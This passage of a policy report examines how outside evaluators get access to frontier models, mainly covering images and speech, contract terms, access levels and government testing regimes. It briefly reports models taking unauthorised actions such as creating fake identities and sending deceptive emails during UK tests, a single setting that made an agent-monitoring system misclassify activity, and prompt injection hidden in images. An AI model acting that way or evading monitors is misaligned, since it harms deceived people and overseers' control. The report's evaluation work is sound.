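| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, including during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

None of these assignments, as OpenAI describes them, singles out images, speech or video. Transluce's comes closest, since in reviewing coverage it could check whether OpenAI tests alignment with spoken or visual prompts. Transluce and OpenAI also plan about eight more weeks of work in early 2027 on how test results affect the decision to release a model. That would be a good time to ask what OpenAI does when a model has passed its text tests but nobody outside the company has tested its voice abilities.

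Apollo's agreement has the most detailed publication terms. Apollo will write two reports, and OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not request redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect what readers can judge. According to the terms quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo may not publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

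These terms are better for readers than the ones METR and Redwood had in the summer. The agreement is weaker on what Apollo can find out. OpenAI may withhold material because of security risks, intellectual property or technical difficulty. It also chooses which employees Apollo may interview, although Apollo can suggest names, as UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports. Follow-up on confidential matters has to go through OpenAI, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026). An engineer with doubts about a model could easily be left off the interview list, and Apollo might never learn of those doubts.

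In September, Sam Altman had promised embedded evaluators the same access as employees, after Anthropic made a similar pledge. Anthropic had already given METR researchers such access, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI шукає загрози у власному ШІ*. thezvi welcomed the choice of organisations but concluded that the November terms fell well short of Altman's promise. thezvi also quoted three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired and who agreed. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled that colleagues had no good answer when he asked why outside auditors had to negotiate for small improvements in access after Altman had made a public commitment.

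Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI can often approve individual researchers and that it sets different terms for each organisation. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation has sued OpenAI, which is a conflict of interest, but the objection is still serious. Different terms are reasonable for different tasks, but a company that approves the people, the questions and the interviews has a lot of influence over what an assessor can find. Apollo's freedom to write its own conclusions only partly offsets that influence.

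### Payment and the AEF-1 standard

OpenAI offers to compensate all its third-party assessors with money, free use of its models or both, though some decline. The company says no payment depends on the results, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. An evaluator may still hope for more work, and even an unpaid one needs access to the next model. A reader commenting on the LessWrong post *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* made this argument about an earlier METR and Redwood report, writing that OpenAI could limit future access or stop providing free tokens if it disliked their findings. This possibility is a reason to read such reports carefully, but it is not evidence that METR or Redwood softened anything.

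Evaluators differ in how well they can resist this pressure. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it can risk losing a developer's goodwill more easily than most. Apollo declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, according to its *Scheming research*. Goodfire reportedly turned down a takeover by OpenAI. A freelance phonetician or child-safety consultant has much less bargaining power. She has probably signed away the right to object in public if OpenAI refuses to let her publish, and she may need the next contract.

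The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations that includes METR and Transluce, has tried to set common minimum conditions for third-party evaluations. Its standard, AEF-1, asks for a baseline of independence, access and transparency. Common conditions would spare each evaluator from bargaining alone and give readers something to compare a contract with. OpenAI's policy on payment fits the aim of independence well. The ban on independently disclosing redactions, which METR and Redwood accepted in the summer of 2026, is hard to reconcile with transparency. Even with independence, access and transparency, an evaluator could still test a multimodal model only with typed prompts.

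## What model versions, interfaces and time testers receive

The developer generally decides, before testing starts, which model version, safeguards and interface an evaluator gets and how long she has. Any of these can change her findings. For example, an evaluator testing whether a new voice model will imitate the person talking to it may get a checkpoint from March or one from June, with the classifier that cuts off unapproved voices on or off. She may have to hold each conversation herself in a phone app, or she may be able to send thousands of recordings through an API. She may have three days or three months.

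The right setting depends on the question. She can measure how often a customer would hear the imitation by testing with the classifier on, and how often the network produces it by testing with the classifier off. The second measurement matters if somebody later finds a way around the classifier. A June checkpoint is closer to what the public will get, but a March checkpoint leaves the developer more time to fix the problems she finds.

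### Access levels AL1 to AL3

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) offer the most detailed vocabulary for these choices in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They distinguish three things a tester can receive: access to the model, information about it, and time.

Their definition of black-box access is broader than the name suggests. It can include several checkpoints, a helpful-only model, the option to turn input and output filters on or off, and the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Grey-box access adds log-probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each possible next token. With these, a tester can read how strongly a model favors answer B on a multiple-choice question from a single run, instead of asking many times and counting the answers. Grey-box access also allows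 fine-tuning, or further training on the tester's own examples, which can bring out abilities that ordinary prompts miss.

The information testers receive can cover the training data, the settings of the finished product, the developer's own test results and the safeguards. Some of it prevents simple mistakes. For example, an evaluator who knew that OpenAI had instructed GPT-4o not to sing would not conclude that the model was unable to sing.

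Charnock and colleagues combine the three aspects into access levels, each of which includes everything in the level before it.

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Black-box, with checkpoints, a helpful-only version, chain of thought and a switch for the filters | Adds fine-tuning, log-probabilities, control over how the model picks tokens, and the filters' responses | Adds the network's internal activity, more flexible fine-tuning and direct access to the filters |
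| Information | System prompt, tools, outline of the training data, safeguards and their performance, assertions about the developer's own tests | Adds the methods of those tests and the product's run-time settings | Adds full test reports and transcripts, and a detailed breakdown of the training data |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Might suit | Minor updates and low-risk models | Models with much greater abilities than the last | Releases that depend on the result |

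They think companies could offer AL2 now without much security risk. In January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed frontier model. Goodfire's November agreement to study the internal workings of OpenAI's models is a step toward such testing.

This scheme does not treat modality as a category of access. It mentions modality once, in a list of things a developer might disclose about its training data, one of which is how common dual-use topics (subjects with both peaceful and harmful applications) are in each language and modality. AL2 leaves that item out because it includes no more information about training data than AL1 does, as no company appeared to have disclosed more.

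A developer could therefore give an evaluator an interface that accepts only typed text, supply every item in the AL2 column, and correctly describe the access as AL2. Readers could not tell from the label that the evaluator had never shown the model a picture. To fix this, each description of access could list the inputs and outputs open to the tester and the filters turned off for each. Saying only "filters off" would be ambiguous for a model like GPT-4o, which had one classifier for the words in a conversation and another for the voice.

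### What extra queries can replace

Charnock and colleagues doubt that a developer can generally make up for refusing one kind of access by offering another. They write that log-probabilities can partly compensate for a short test, but that a backdoor (a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour) may be very hard to find by querying alone, even for someone who has seen all the training data.

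Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured some of these trade-offs. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as auditors. They varied how much of the target model's interior each probe could see, how many queries it got, and how large it was. If two combinations of these resources gave equally good audits, an auditor could trade one resource for another.

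The results depended heavily on the task. One task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people:

gap = |average prediction for group 1 − average prediction for group 0|

Across 1,650 small classifiers, more queries and larger probes improved the estimate of an average more than access to the classifiers' internals did. This is unsurprising, since an outsider can measure an average by sending more queries. Access to internals was decisive in another task, where a dishonest developer sometimes replaced the model's real response with its response to a different input. In detecting lies by four language models, access to a first hidden layer made the crucial difference, while extra queries and larger probes helped modestly. Deeper access did not always help when the probe had not been trained on that kind of lie.

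Many questions about images and speech resemble the fairness task, such as how often a model misreads handwriting or whether it misunderstands Glaswegians more often than Londoners. To answer them, an evaluator would probably do better to negotiate for a large number of queries than for access to the network's internals. This is only an analogy, because none of the three tasks involved images or sound, and the classifiers in the fairness task took five numbers as input. Goyal and colleagues also point out that a cleverer auditor might get more from the same resources than they did with their probes.

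### GPT-4o's red teamers, phase by phase

OpenAI published the terms of each phase of GPT-4o's external red teaming, which ran from early March to late June 2024.

| Phase | Red teamers | Inputs | Outputs | Interface | Maturity of model and safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Audio, text | Audio, text | Internal tool, single exchanges | Early checkpoints still in development |
| 2 | 30 | Audio, images, text | Audio, text | Internal tool, single and longer exchanges | Checkpoints with early safeguards |
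| 3 | 65 | Audio, images, text | Audio, images, text | Internal tool, longer exchanges | Checkpoints and release candidates with improved safeguards |
| 4 | 65 | Audio, video | Audio | Voice mode in the iPhone app, live conversation | Final release candidates |

The phases add up to 170 places, while OpenAI counts "more than 100" people, so some of them probably took part more than once.

Testers could use speech in every phase, which was sensible for a model whose main novelty was live conversation. The other new modalities got much less attention. Only the third group could generate images, and video was available only at the end, through the app. Testing in the app is the best way to find out what customers will experience, but it makes the causes of problems hard to identify. If the model didn't respond to something in a video, a tester would have trouble telling whether the model had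 missed it or the app had never sent that frame. The tester couldn't easily check by trying again, because live conversations are hard to repeat exactly.

Even in speech, testers in different phases could find different things. The first ten had only single exchanges, so they could not find faults that appeared only after several minutes of conversation. But they had the best chance of influencing the design, because OpenAI had hardly begun to build the safeguards.

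METR and Apollo Research, which had established tests of dangerous abilities, ran their scored tests after the text-output release and focused on text and vision. The people with the most access to the voice explored it freely.

OpenAI's own tests had a similar gap. The company scored GPT-4o's speech on measures such as refusals and speaker identification, but most of its Preparedness evaluations, which look for catastrophic risks, focused on text and vision. Those evaluations covered hacking, biological and other weapons, autonomy and persuasion, and only persuasion had an audio test.

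That test showed why voice should have a separate result. More than 3,800 people in American states without competitive Senate races took part. Audio clips voiced by GPT-4o shifted opinions 78% as much as clips made by humans, and conversations with it shifted them 65% as much as conversations with a person. OpenAI rated voice as a low persuasion risk, while text had just crossed into medium. The comparison isn't clean, because the text study asked about political topics and the voice study asked about hypothetical party preferences, but nobody could have worked out the voice rating from the text score.

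### Days instead of weeks

By January 2026, outside evaluators rarely had more than a few weeks with a model and often had only days, according to Brundage and colleagues. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute got less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

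SecureBio had access to two checkpoints of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, or six working days at most. It gave the newer checkpoint four sets of biology questions, one of them with images, and had it carry out laboratory planning and design tasks on a computer. Three experts also spent about 22 hours in open-ended conversation with the two checkpoints. SecureBio found that the model had extensive knowledge of virology, but did not systematically test whether a determined user could get round the safeguards.

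OpenAI turned off the API's biological filters for this work but did not supply a helpful-only model, so the checkpoints still refused some requests. On a test of protein design, they refused so often that SecureBio could draw few conclusions from the remaining answers. SecureBio also wanted to compare how well GPT-5.5 and the earlier GPT-5.4 refused harmful requests, but only its GPT-5.4 figures included the filters, so it couldn't tell how accurately GPT-5.5 would refuse requests once released. An evaluator needs both a helpful-only model and the complete product.

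Charnock and colleagues argue that with three weeks or less, evaluators can usually run existing tests and find obvious faults, but can't design new tests or repeat failed ones. This is a particular problem for a new modality, for which a suitable test may not exist yet. For example, an evaluator who wants to test how a model responds to overlapping voices may have to spend the first week making recordings.

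Speech is also slow. Suppose a voice model imitates its user in one of every 1,000 five-minute calls. The chance of hearing this at least once in n calls is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

In 22 hours, the time SecureBio's experts spent in conversation, testers could make 264 such calls one after another and would have about a 23% chance of catching the fault. For a 95% chance, they would need about 3,000 calls, or 250 hours of talking. With an API that allowed 100 calls at once, they could finish in two and a half hours, if they had prepared recorded speakers for the model to talk to. The limit on simultaneous calls can therefore matter more than the number of days testers get.

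Brundage and colleagues describe such limits as "crushingly low" in practice. They also list other obstacles that shorten an already short test. An API may have bugs that show up only after hours of running, and very large models can take so long to reply that the connection fails. Developers sometimes update a model in the middle of a test, which invalidates the earlier results, or silently switch to a cheaper version when their servers are busy. An evaluator who finds that a model has become worse at reading X-rays may therefore have been testing the cheaper version.

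More time has disadvantages too. A long evaluation may delay a release or take up the developer's staff time. If the developer keeps training the model in the meantime, the evaluator's version may also be out of date by the end. Giving evaluators the same checkpoint throughout, then briefly repeating the most important tests on the final version, would deal with much of this.

### Leaks, theft and misuse

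Developers have good reason to limit what they give testers, because they can cancel a login but can't recall a file that thousands of people have copied. In February 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the complete model, including its weights (the numbers that training produced), ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

Even smaller disclosures, such as log-probabilities, have let researchers work out details of a model's size and design. A criminal who stole an evaluator's login could misuse a helpful-only model, and so could a dishonest evaluator. In 2026 some outside cyber evaluations went beyond their intended boundaries, and OpenAI said it would review how it assesses requests for internet access or lowered safeguards.

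The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, has tried to sort these dangers by the kind of access that creates them. In Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, the result is an Access–Risk Matrix, based on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts. It rates eight kinds of access against seven security risks and one outcome, the use of a model to cause real-world harm. "High" means that an attack would be much harder without that access, "medium" that the access helps without being the main route, and "low" that it contributes only indirectly. These are some of the ratings:

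| Kind of access | Theft of the model | Tampering with the model | Getting round safeguards | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending queries | Medium | Not applicable | High | Low |
| Reading the model's internals | High | Not applicable | Medium | High |
| Changing the model's internals | Medium | High | High | Medium |
| Training data | Not applicable | Medium | Low | High |
| Evaluation data and results | Not applicable | Low | Medium | High |

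Hurel and colleagues conclude that permission to change a model's internals is the riskiest kind of access overall, and that queries and evaluation data are among the safest. They call the ratings indicative, and some of the attacks they are based on are still theoretical. Google supported the project, and developers like it benefit if policymakers take the dangers of outside access seriously. However, the low overall rating for queries does little to support a company that wants to keep testers out.

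The "high" in the first row rates query access itself rather than what an evaluator's access adds to everyone else's. Queries are the main way to get round a model's safeguards, but every customer of a released model can send them. An evaluator's access therefore adds almost nothing for a public product, though it could add a lot for an unreleased model without filters.

Neither the matrix nor the access levels distinguish between modalities, but photographs and recordings are queries just as text is. By the matrix's logic, an evaluator who can send pictures as well as text is still in one of the least risky rows. Fear of theft is a good reason to refuse her the weights but a weak reason to limit her to text. The exception is speech output without a voice classifier, since someone who stole her login might be able to produce speech in other people's voices. A developer could reasonably insist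 on extra precautions for that version.

The demand on staff time is harder to dismiss. Staff have to vet evaluators, set up their accounts, answer their questions and investigate API failures. If a modality has no public interface yet, engineers may have to build one for testers, as OpenAI presumably did with the internal tool for its first three groups of GPT-4o red teamers. Evaluations also cost money. Brundage and colleagues estimate, very loosely, that even a limited audit lasting a few weeks to a few months would cost $300,000 to $600,000.

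### Safer ways to give access

Most of the remedies that Hurel and colleagues propose are standard computer security practice. Logins should expire automatically and require a hardware key. Each evaluator should get only the access the task needs, and the developer should log the sessions. Evaluators should have rules for storing and later destroying the model's outputs. These measures make a stolen login much less useful, although an expiring login would not have protected Meta's weights.

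Some controls get in the way of good testing. Hurel and colleagues suggest that developers review the pattern of an evaluator's queries to catch anyone trying to reconstruct the model. Brundage and colleagues instead want a test environment that the developer can't observe, so that the questions stay secret. Both concerns are legitimate. If a set of 500 photographs with carefully checked answers leaked, replacing it might take months.

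Structured access is one compromise. The developer keeps the model on its own servers but offers selected grey-box or white-box tools through an API. For example, the evaluator might examine the network's activity while it processes a recording, without being able to download the weights. This protects the developer's secrets better than the evaluator's, because the evaluator's recordings still go to the developer's servers.

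Evaluators can also work on the developer's premises. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, argue that deep access is safer there, where the developer can provide the computer and control what leaves the room. Other fields already use similar arrangements. The European Central Bank's inspectors get a lockable office inside the bank they are inspecting and can read its systems without changing them. In American patent cases, the other side's experts read source code on a secured computer and can't take copies away.

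In March 2026, one METR researcher spent three weeks at Anthropic testing part of the system that monitors the company's AI agents. METR found that changing a single setting could make the system misclassify an agent's activity, which made monitoring much less likely. It described the flaw as "highly non-obvious" to anyone who didn't know Anthropic's infrastructure. An evaluator with only API access would have been very unlikely to find it.

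Even researchers working on site can have limited access and time. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI investigating its agents' behavior in a security incident. They had seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved. They had so much material to review that they had to delegate a large part of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

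Charnock and colleagues suggest separating on-site evaluators from unrelated teams and making them wait before they can join a rival, so that they don't carry secrets to a competitor. Some American bank examiners must similarly wait a year before working for a bank they supervised. Charnock and colleagues expect the staff time needed to be manageable, since much of the preparation resembles hiring a new employee. They recommend starting with the monitoring of internal agents, the restrictions on those agents, and model alignment. An evaluator could follow the whole programme without testing images or speech.

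Secure enclaves could protect both the developer's model and the evaluator's test. An enclave is a sealed part of a computer that even the machine's owner can't look into. The developer puts in the model, the evaluator puts in the test, and only the agreed results come out. OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, has tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute on Nvidia chips, but only with small systems that were not in commercial use. Enclaves still require everyone to be online at the same time, and such privacy tools probably need to become more efficient before they can routinely handle large evaluations. This inefficiency is a bigger obstacle for video than for text. At Google's rate of 15,780 tokens per minute of video, a test with a thousand one-minute clips would put nearly 16 million input tokens through the enclave.

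## Government testers and laws on outside evaluation

Developers choose most of their outside testers and set the terms. The two best-known government testers, CAISI in the United States and the AI Security Institute in Britain, also work by agreement with the companies and cannot order a developer to hand over a model. The European Union's AI Office has had the power to do so since 2 August 2026.

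Under most current arrangements, a company about to release a model that reads photographs and holds spoken conversations could let outsiders use it only by typing.

| Arrangement | Legal force | Would typed access be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI's agreements with five developers | Voluntary | Yes, as far as the public terms show |
| UK AI Security Institute's agreements | Voluntary | Yes |
| US review of "covered" frontier models | Voluntary, with unpublished terms | Probably, since the benchmarks measure hacking |
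| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | The Act is binding, the Code voluntary | Doubtful where images or speech add to a systemic risk |
| California's SB 53 | Binding since January 2026 | Yes, and so would no outside access at all |
| New York's RAISE Act | Binding from January 2027 | As in California |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Voluntary | Yes |

### CAISI's agreements with five developers

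OpenAI and Anthropic made the first testing agreements in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), later renegotiated both to fit the Trump administration's priorities, and on 5 May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes testing before and after release. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased.

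Rozen and Godoy reported that Google DeepMind would provide "proprietary models" and data, while Microsoft spoke of building shared datasets and did not name a model. Anthropic had already given CAISI released and unreleased models, with documentation of the models' known vulnerabilities and safety mechanisms. None of these descriptions mentions images, speech or video.

CAISI concentrates on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. That title is CAISI's new name, adopted after President Trump told federal agencies in September to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" where the law allows. CAISI's recent work follows those priorities. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a set of 600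 questions on chemistry with both peaceful and harmful uses. Scale AI tested about 30 frontier models on it, and they generally answered about half the questions correctly. In November, CAISI also asked for comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft guide to measuring uplift, or how much a model adds to what a person could do without it.

Developers often give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, for example by switching off the filters or supplying a helpful-only model. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compared a Chinese model with American ones. CAISI measured the abilities of GPT-5.5 and two Anthropic models with the filters off but the refusal training intact, so refusals may have lowered some scores. It then turned the filters back on to test the safeguards of GPT-5.5 and several Claude models as the public gets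 them. SecureBio could not test the safeguards in that form when it evaluated GPT-5.5 before release.

The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, where officials can use secret information, such as knowledge of a hostile state's weapons programme. CAISI itself leads only unclassified evaluations. An executive order of June 2026 gives security agencies the main role in testing models' hacking abilities. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the order directs them to build classified benchmarks, and the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The federation objects that outsiders cannot catch mistakes.

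Developers can volunteer a model that meets the standard for up to 30 days of government review before release. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the White House settled the details with leading companies in August but did not publish them. Officials reportedly want models nearly ready for launch, which leaves developers little time to fix any serious fault found in the review.

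CAISI has little influence. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, no federal agency or AI company has a legal duty to listen to it, and it has only about $15 million this year. In May, White House officials told it to take down its announcement of the new agreements. In June, administration officials told it to stop publishing model assessments while they implemented the executive order, according to the Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI did not stop entirely, since its assessment of GLM-5.2 is dated 8 July.

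### Images and sound in CAISI's published tests

The GLM-5.2 assessment reports results on nine capability benchmarks in hacking, software, science and mathematics. CAISI describes two of the three mathematics sets as text-only, and none of the nine descriptions mentions images, audio or video. The choice of model partly explains this, since NVIDIA's *GLM-5.2* lists only text as the model's training data, and a fair comparison with a text model has to use text. CAISI also ran the same benchmarks on GPT-5.5, which can read images, but those scores don't measure that ability.

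CAISI had tested another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April. One of the nine benchmarks it used in that test, ARC-AGI-2, consists of puzzles made of coloured grids. Testers usually give language models the grids as rows of numbers, so a model can score well without processing any images.

CAISI also tests whether an attacker can hijack an AI agent by hiding instructions in the emails, calendar events and documents it reads. An attacker could also put instructions in an image, as contestants did in Gray Swan's 2025 contest, but CAISI's description of its test does not include this method.

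CAISI's work with OpenAI on ChatGPT Agent may have involved image input, because the product could operate a web browser from screenshots. They found flaws that could have let an attacker take over the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI's account, as Rozen and Godoy relay it, includes no separate result for images.

These reports therefore contain no CAISI score for how well a frontier model handles images, audio or video. CAISI has published only a small part of its work, so the reports are weak evidence about the rest. For example, it may have tested unreleased models on thousands of photographs. Its parent agency, NIST, has relevant expertise, since other teams there have tested face-recognition and speaker-recognition software for more than twenty years.

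### The UK AI Security Institute

Britain's institute cannot require companies to provide a model either. It relies on cooperation, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind promised in non-binding memorandums with the British government in 2025. It has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer. OpenAI's model card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's system card for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the institute found, but none that CAISI found.

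The institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and a former official of GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, became its interim director. These links give it a route to classified expertise. It also gets models with reduced safeguards. In July 2026 it turned off important cyber-safety classifiers and gave models internet access for hacking tests. Nolan reported that the models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, including creating fake identities and sending deceptive emails. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. Precautions against such actions would also matter in tests of voice models, because a tester who connected an unfiltered one to a telephone line could end up deceiving real people in a voice they trusted.

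When the British government changed the institute's name from "Safety" to "Security" in February 2025, it said the institute would focus on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. It also created a team with the Home Office to work on criminal misuse, including AI-made images of child abuse. CAISI's short list of priorities, by contrast, includes no harm that consists of pictures. Neither set of priorities covers biased portrayals of people, which OpenAI asked its red teamers to look for in DALL-E 3.

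The institute's free testing framework, Inspect, accepts images, audio and video as prompts, and the public collection of tests for Inspect includes MMMU, which has college-level questions with diagrams and other pictures. But the institute's best-known results come from text, code and agents. Its researchers helped run a 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, in which nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed politics with 19 language models by typing. The study's size makes it strong evidence about typed persuasion, but it did not test how persuasive the same models would be aloud. That may differ, since OpenAI had given GPT-4o different persuasion ratings for voice and text.

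### Which image and speech models the EU's rules cover

Duties under the EU's AI Act depend on the kind of model. A general-purpose model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, a model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ calculations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. A large image generator can therefore be a general-purpose model even if it cannot generate text. A model that only transcribes speech does not count, however much computing its training took, because its task is too narrow.

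Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation that covers the model's input and output types, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the data used to train the model. Only providers of models with "systemic risk" must carry out evaluations and adversarial testing. The Act presumes this risk when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a hundred times the first threshold.

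An image or video generator could easily fall between the two thresholds, and its maker could then sell it across Europe without any outside testing beforehand. The Commission could close this gap for a particular generator, because it can designate a smaller model as a systemic risk based on criteria that include its modalities. When a single large model handles text, pictures and sound, the duty to evaluate covers the whole model.

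### The Code of Practice and adequate access

The Act does not explicitly require outside evaluators, but the Code of Practice does. The Code is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the rules on evaluation. Meta has not signed and must show compliance another way.

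Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test a model with systemic risk before release, unless the model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or they looked early for suitable evaluators and found none. In the second case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

The Code also requires adequate access for evaluators, which can include the model's internals, its chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards, depending on the test. Evaluations must cover the modalities relevant to each systemic risk. All signatories must assess four such risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, hacking and harmful manipulation. Text access is probably enough for most hacking tests. It may not be enough for manipulation tests, since a model that can telephone thousands of voters in a warm,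 patient voice may influence people who would ignore its written messages. A company that tested this risk only in text would have trouble defending its assessment.

OpenAI might still keep outsiders from testing the model's voice abilities. The company makes the first judgement about which modalities are relevant, and the Code does not clearly require outsiders to repeat every test that the company's staff have run. OpenAI could, for example, measure spoken persuasion itself and give outside evaluators only a text interface. That would be a poor reading of the Code, but the AI Office would have to challenge it.

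### What the AI Office can do itself

The duties for new models began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Models on sale in the EU before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The AI Office normally starts with a request for information. It sent its first requests on 29 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One group of requests covered safety, security and independent external evaluations, and went to recipients including developers of some of the most advanced models. If the answers are insufficient, the office can evaluate a model itself. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel. The panel has 60 independent experts, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls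 on tech giants*.

The office can demand access to the model for such an evaluation, through an API or other technical means, including the source code, and can appoint outside experts to carry it out. This power is not limited to testing text abilities. A company that obstructs the evaluation risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In serious cases the office can restrict the model's sale in the EU.

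This is the only arrangement in the table under which a public body could insist on hearing an unreleased voice model with its filters off. That body may not have enough staff to make much use of the access. According to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, the unit responsible had 36 people in July. That is enough to run a few serious evaluations a year with outside help, but not to examine the pictures, speech and video of every large model sold in Europe.

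### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models whose training used more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework that describes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a model, they must also report how far outside evaluators took part in assessing those risks, but they can comply by reporting truthfully that none did.

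The release report must list the kinds of output a model supports, but it need not list the kinds of input. Claude Opus 5.5 reads images, but its list would contain only "text", so a reader would not learn from it that there was any image ability to test.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a chemical weapon attack. This definition might cover an AI agent that used cloned voices to steal more than $1 billion without human supervision, but it would not cover sexual deepfakes, however many women they humiliated.

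Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025. The act was later amended and now closely follows California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and does not require outside testing either.

A draft bill in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would have gone further by requiring frontier companies to have a licensed auditor, though not to follow the auditor's advice. Transformer reported that the draft would also have overridden state laws more broadly than most Democrats would accept, which all but ended its chances in the current Congress.

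### The White House accord

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump in September 2026. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* names them as Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Microsoft, which has an agreement with CAISI, is not on that list.

The accord has four layers. A company monitors its models during training and use for risks such as hacking and biological or chemical threats. An internal team checks that these controls work, an independent external auditor or evaluator checks them again, and an independent board committee receives both sets of findings. The accord does not set a common testing method or auditor, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies are to develop standards together at regular meetings. Basu (2026) summarised part of the message to the companies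 as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

OpenAI's November agreements provide for independent assessment, but the outside auditor's task is to check the company's existing controls. If a company has no control against voice imitation, the auditor may have nothing to check in that area. An auditor could even meet the terms of the agreements by studying logs and procedures, without giving the model a prompt or a recording.

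### National security and image-based harms

Governments have good reasons to put weapons and hacking first. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* points out that only they have classified intelligence, experts in weapons defence, and secure computers on which those experts can use the intelligence. A university can study whether a model produces degrading pictures of women, but it can't safely write a realistic test about nerve agents and may not know enough to grade the answers. A mistake about a biological weapon could also kill many people before anyone could correct it, whereas a developer can often tighten an image filter within hours of the first complaints.

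Money also limits how many audits CAISI can run. Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that a limited audit costs $300,000 to $600,000. If CAISI spent all of its $15 million on these audits, it could pay for 25 to 50. It has agreements with five developers that each release several models a year.

Under these priorities, companies remain largely responsible for checking the images their own models produce. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Commission opened an investigation into X over Grok, xAI's chatbot, in January 2026, after manipulated sexual images and possible child abuse material appeared on the platform. The Commission acted under the Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, when the images were already circulating. CAISI signed its agreement with xAI four months later, but its stated priorities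 would not lead it to test Grok's image generator for such material. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned systems that generate non-consensual sexual content or child abuse material. The ban gives companies a strong reason to test their filters, but it does not require them to let outsiders check.

A quick repair also helps less with this kind of harm, because even if a company fixes the filter in an afternoon, the woman in the picture can't get every copy back. Police, data-protection authorities and online-safety regulators may be better suited than CAISI to dealing with such images, but they usually become involved after release, too late for the testing that might have prevented the harm.

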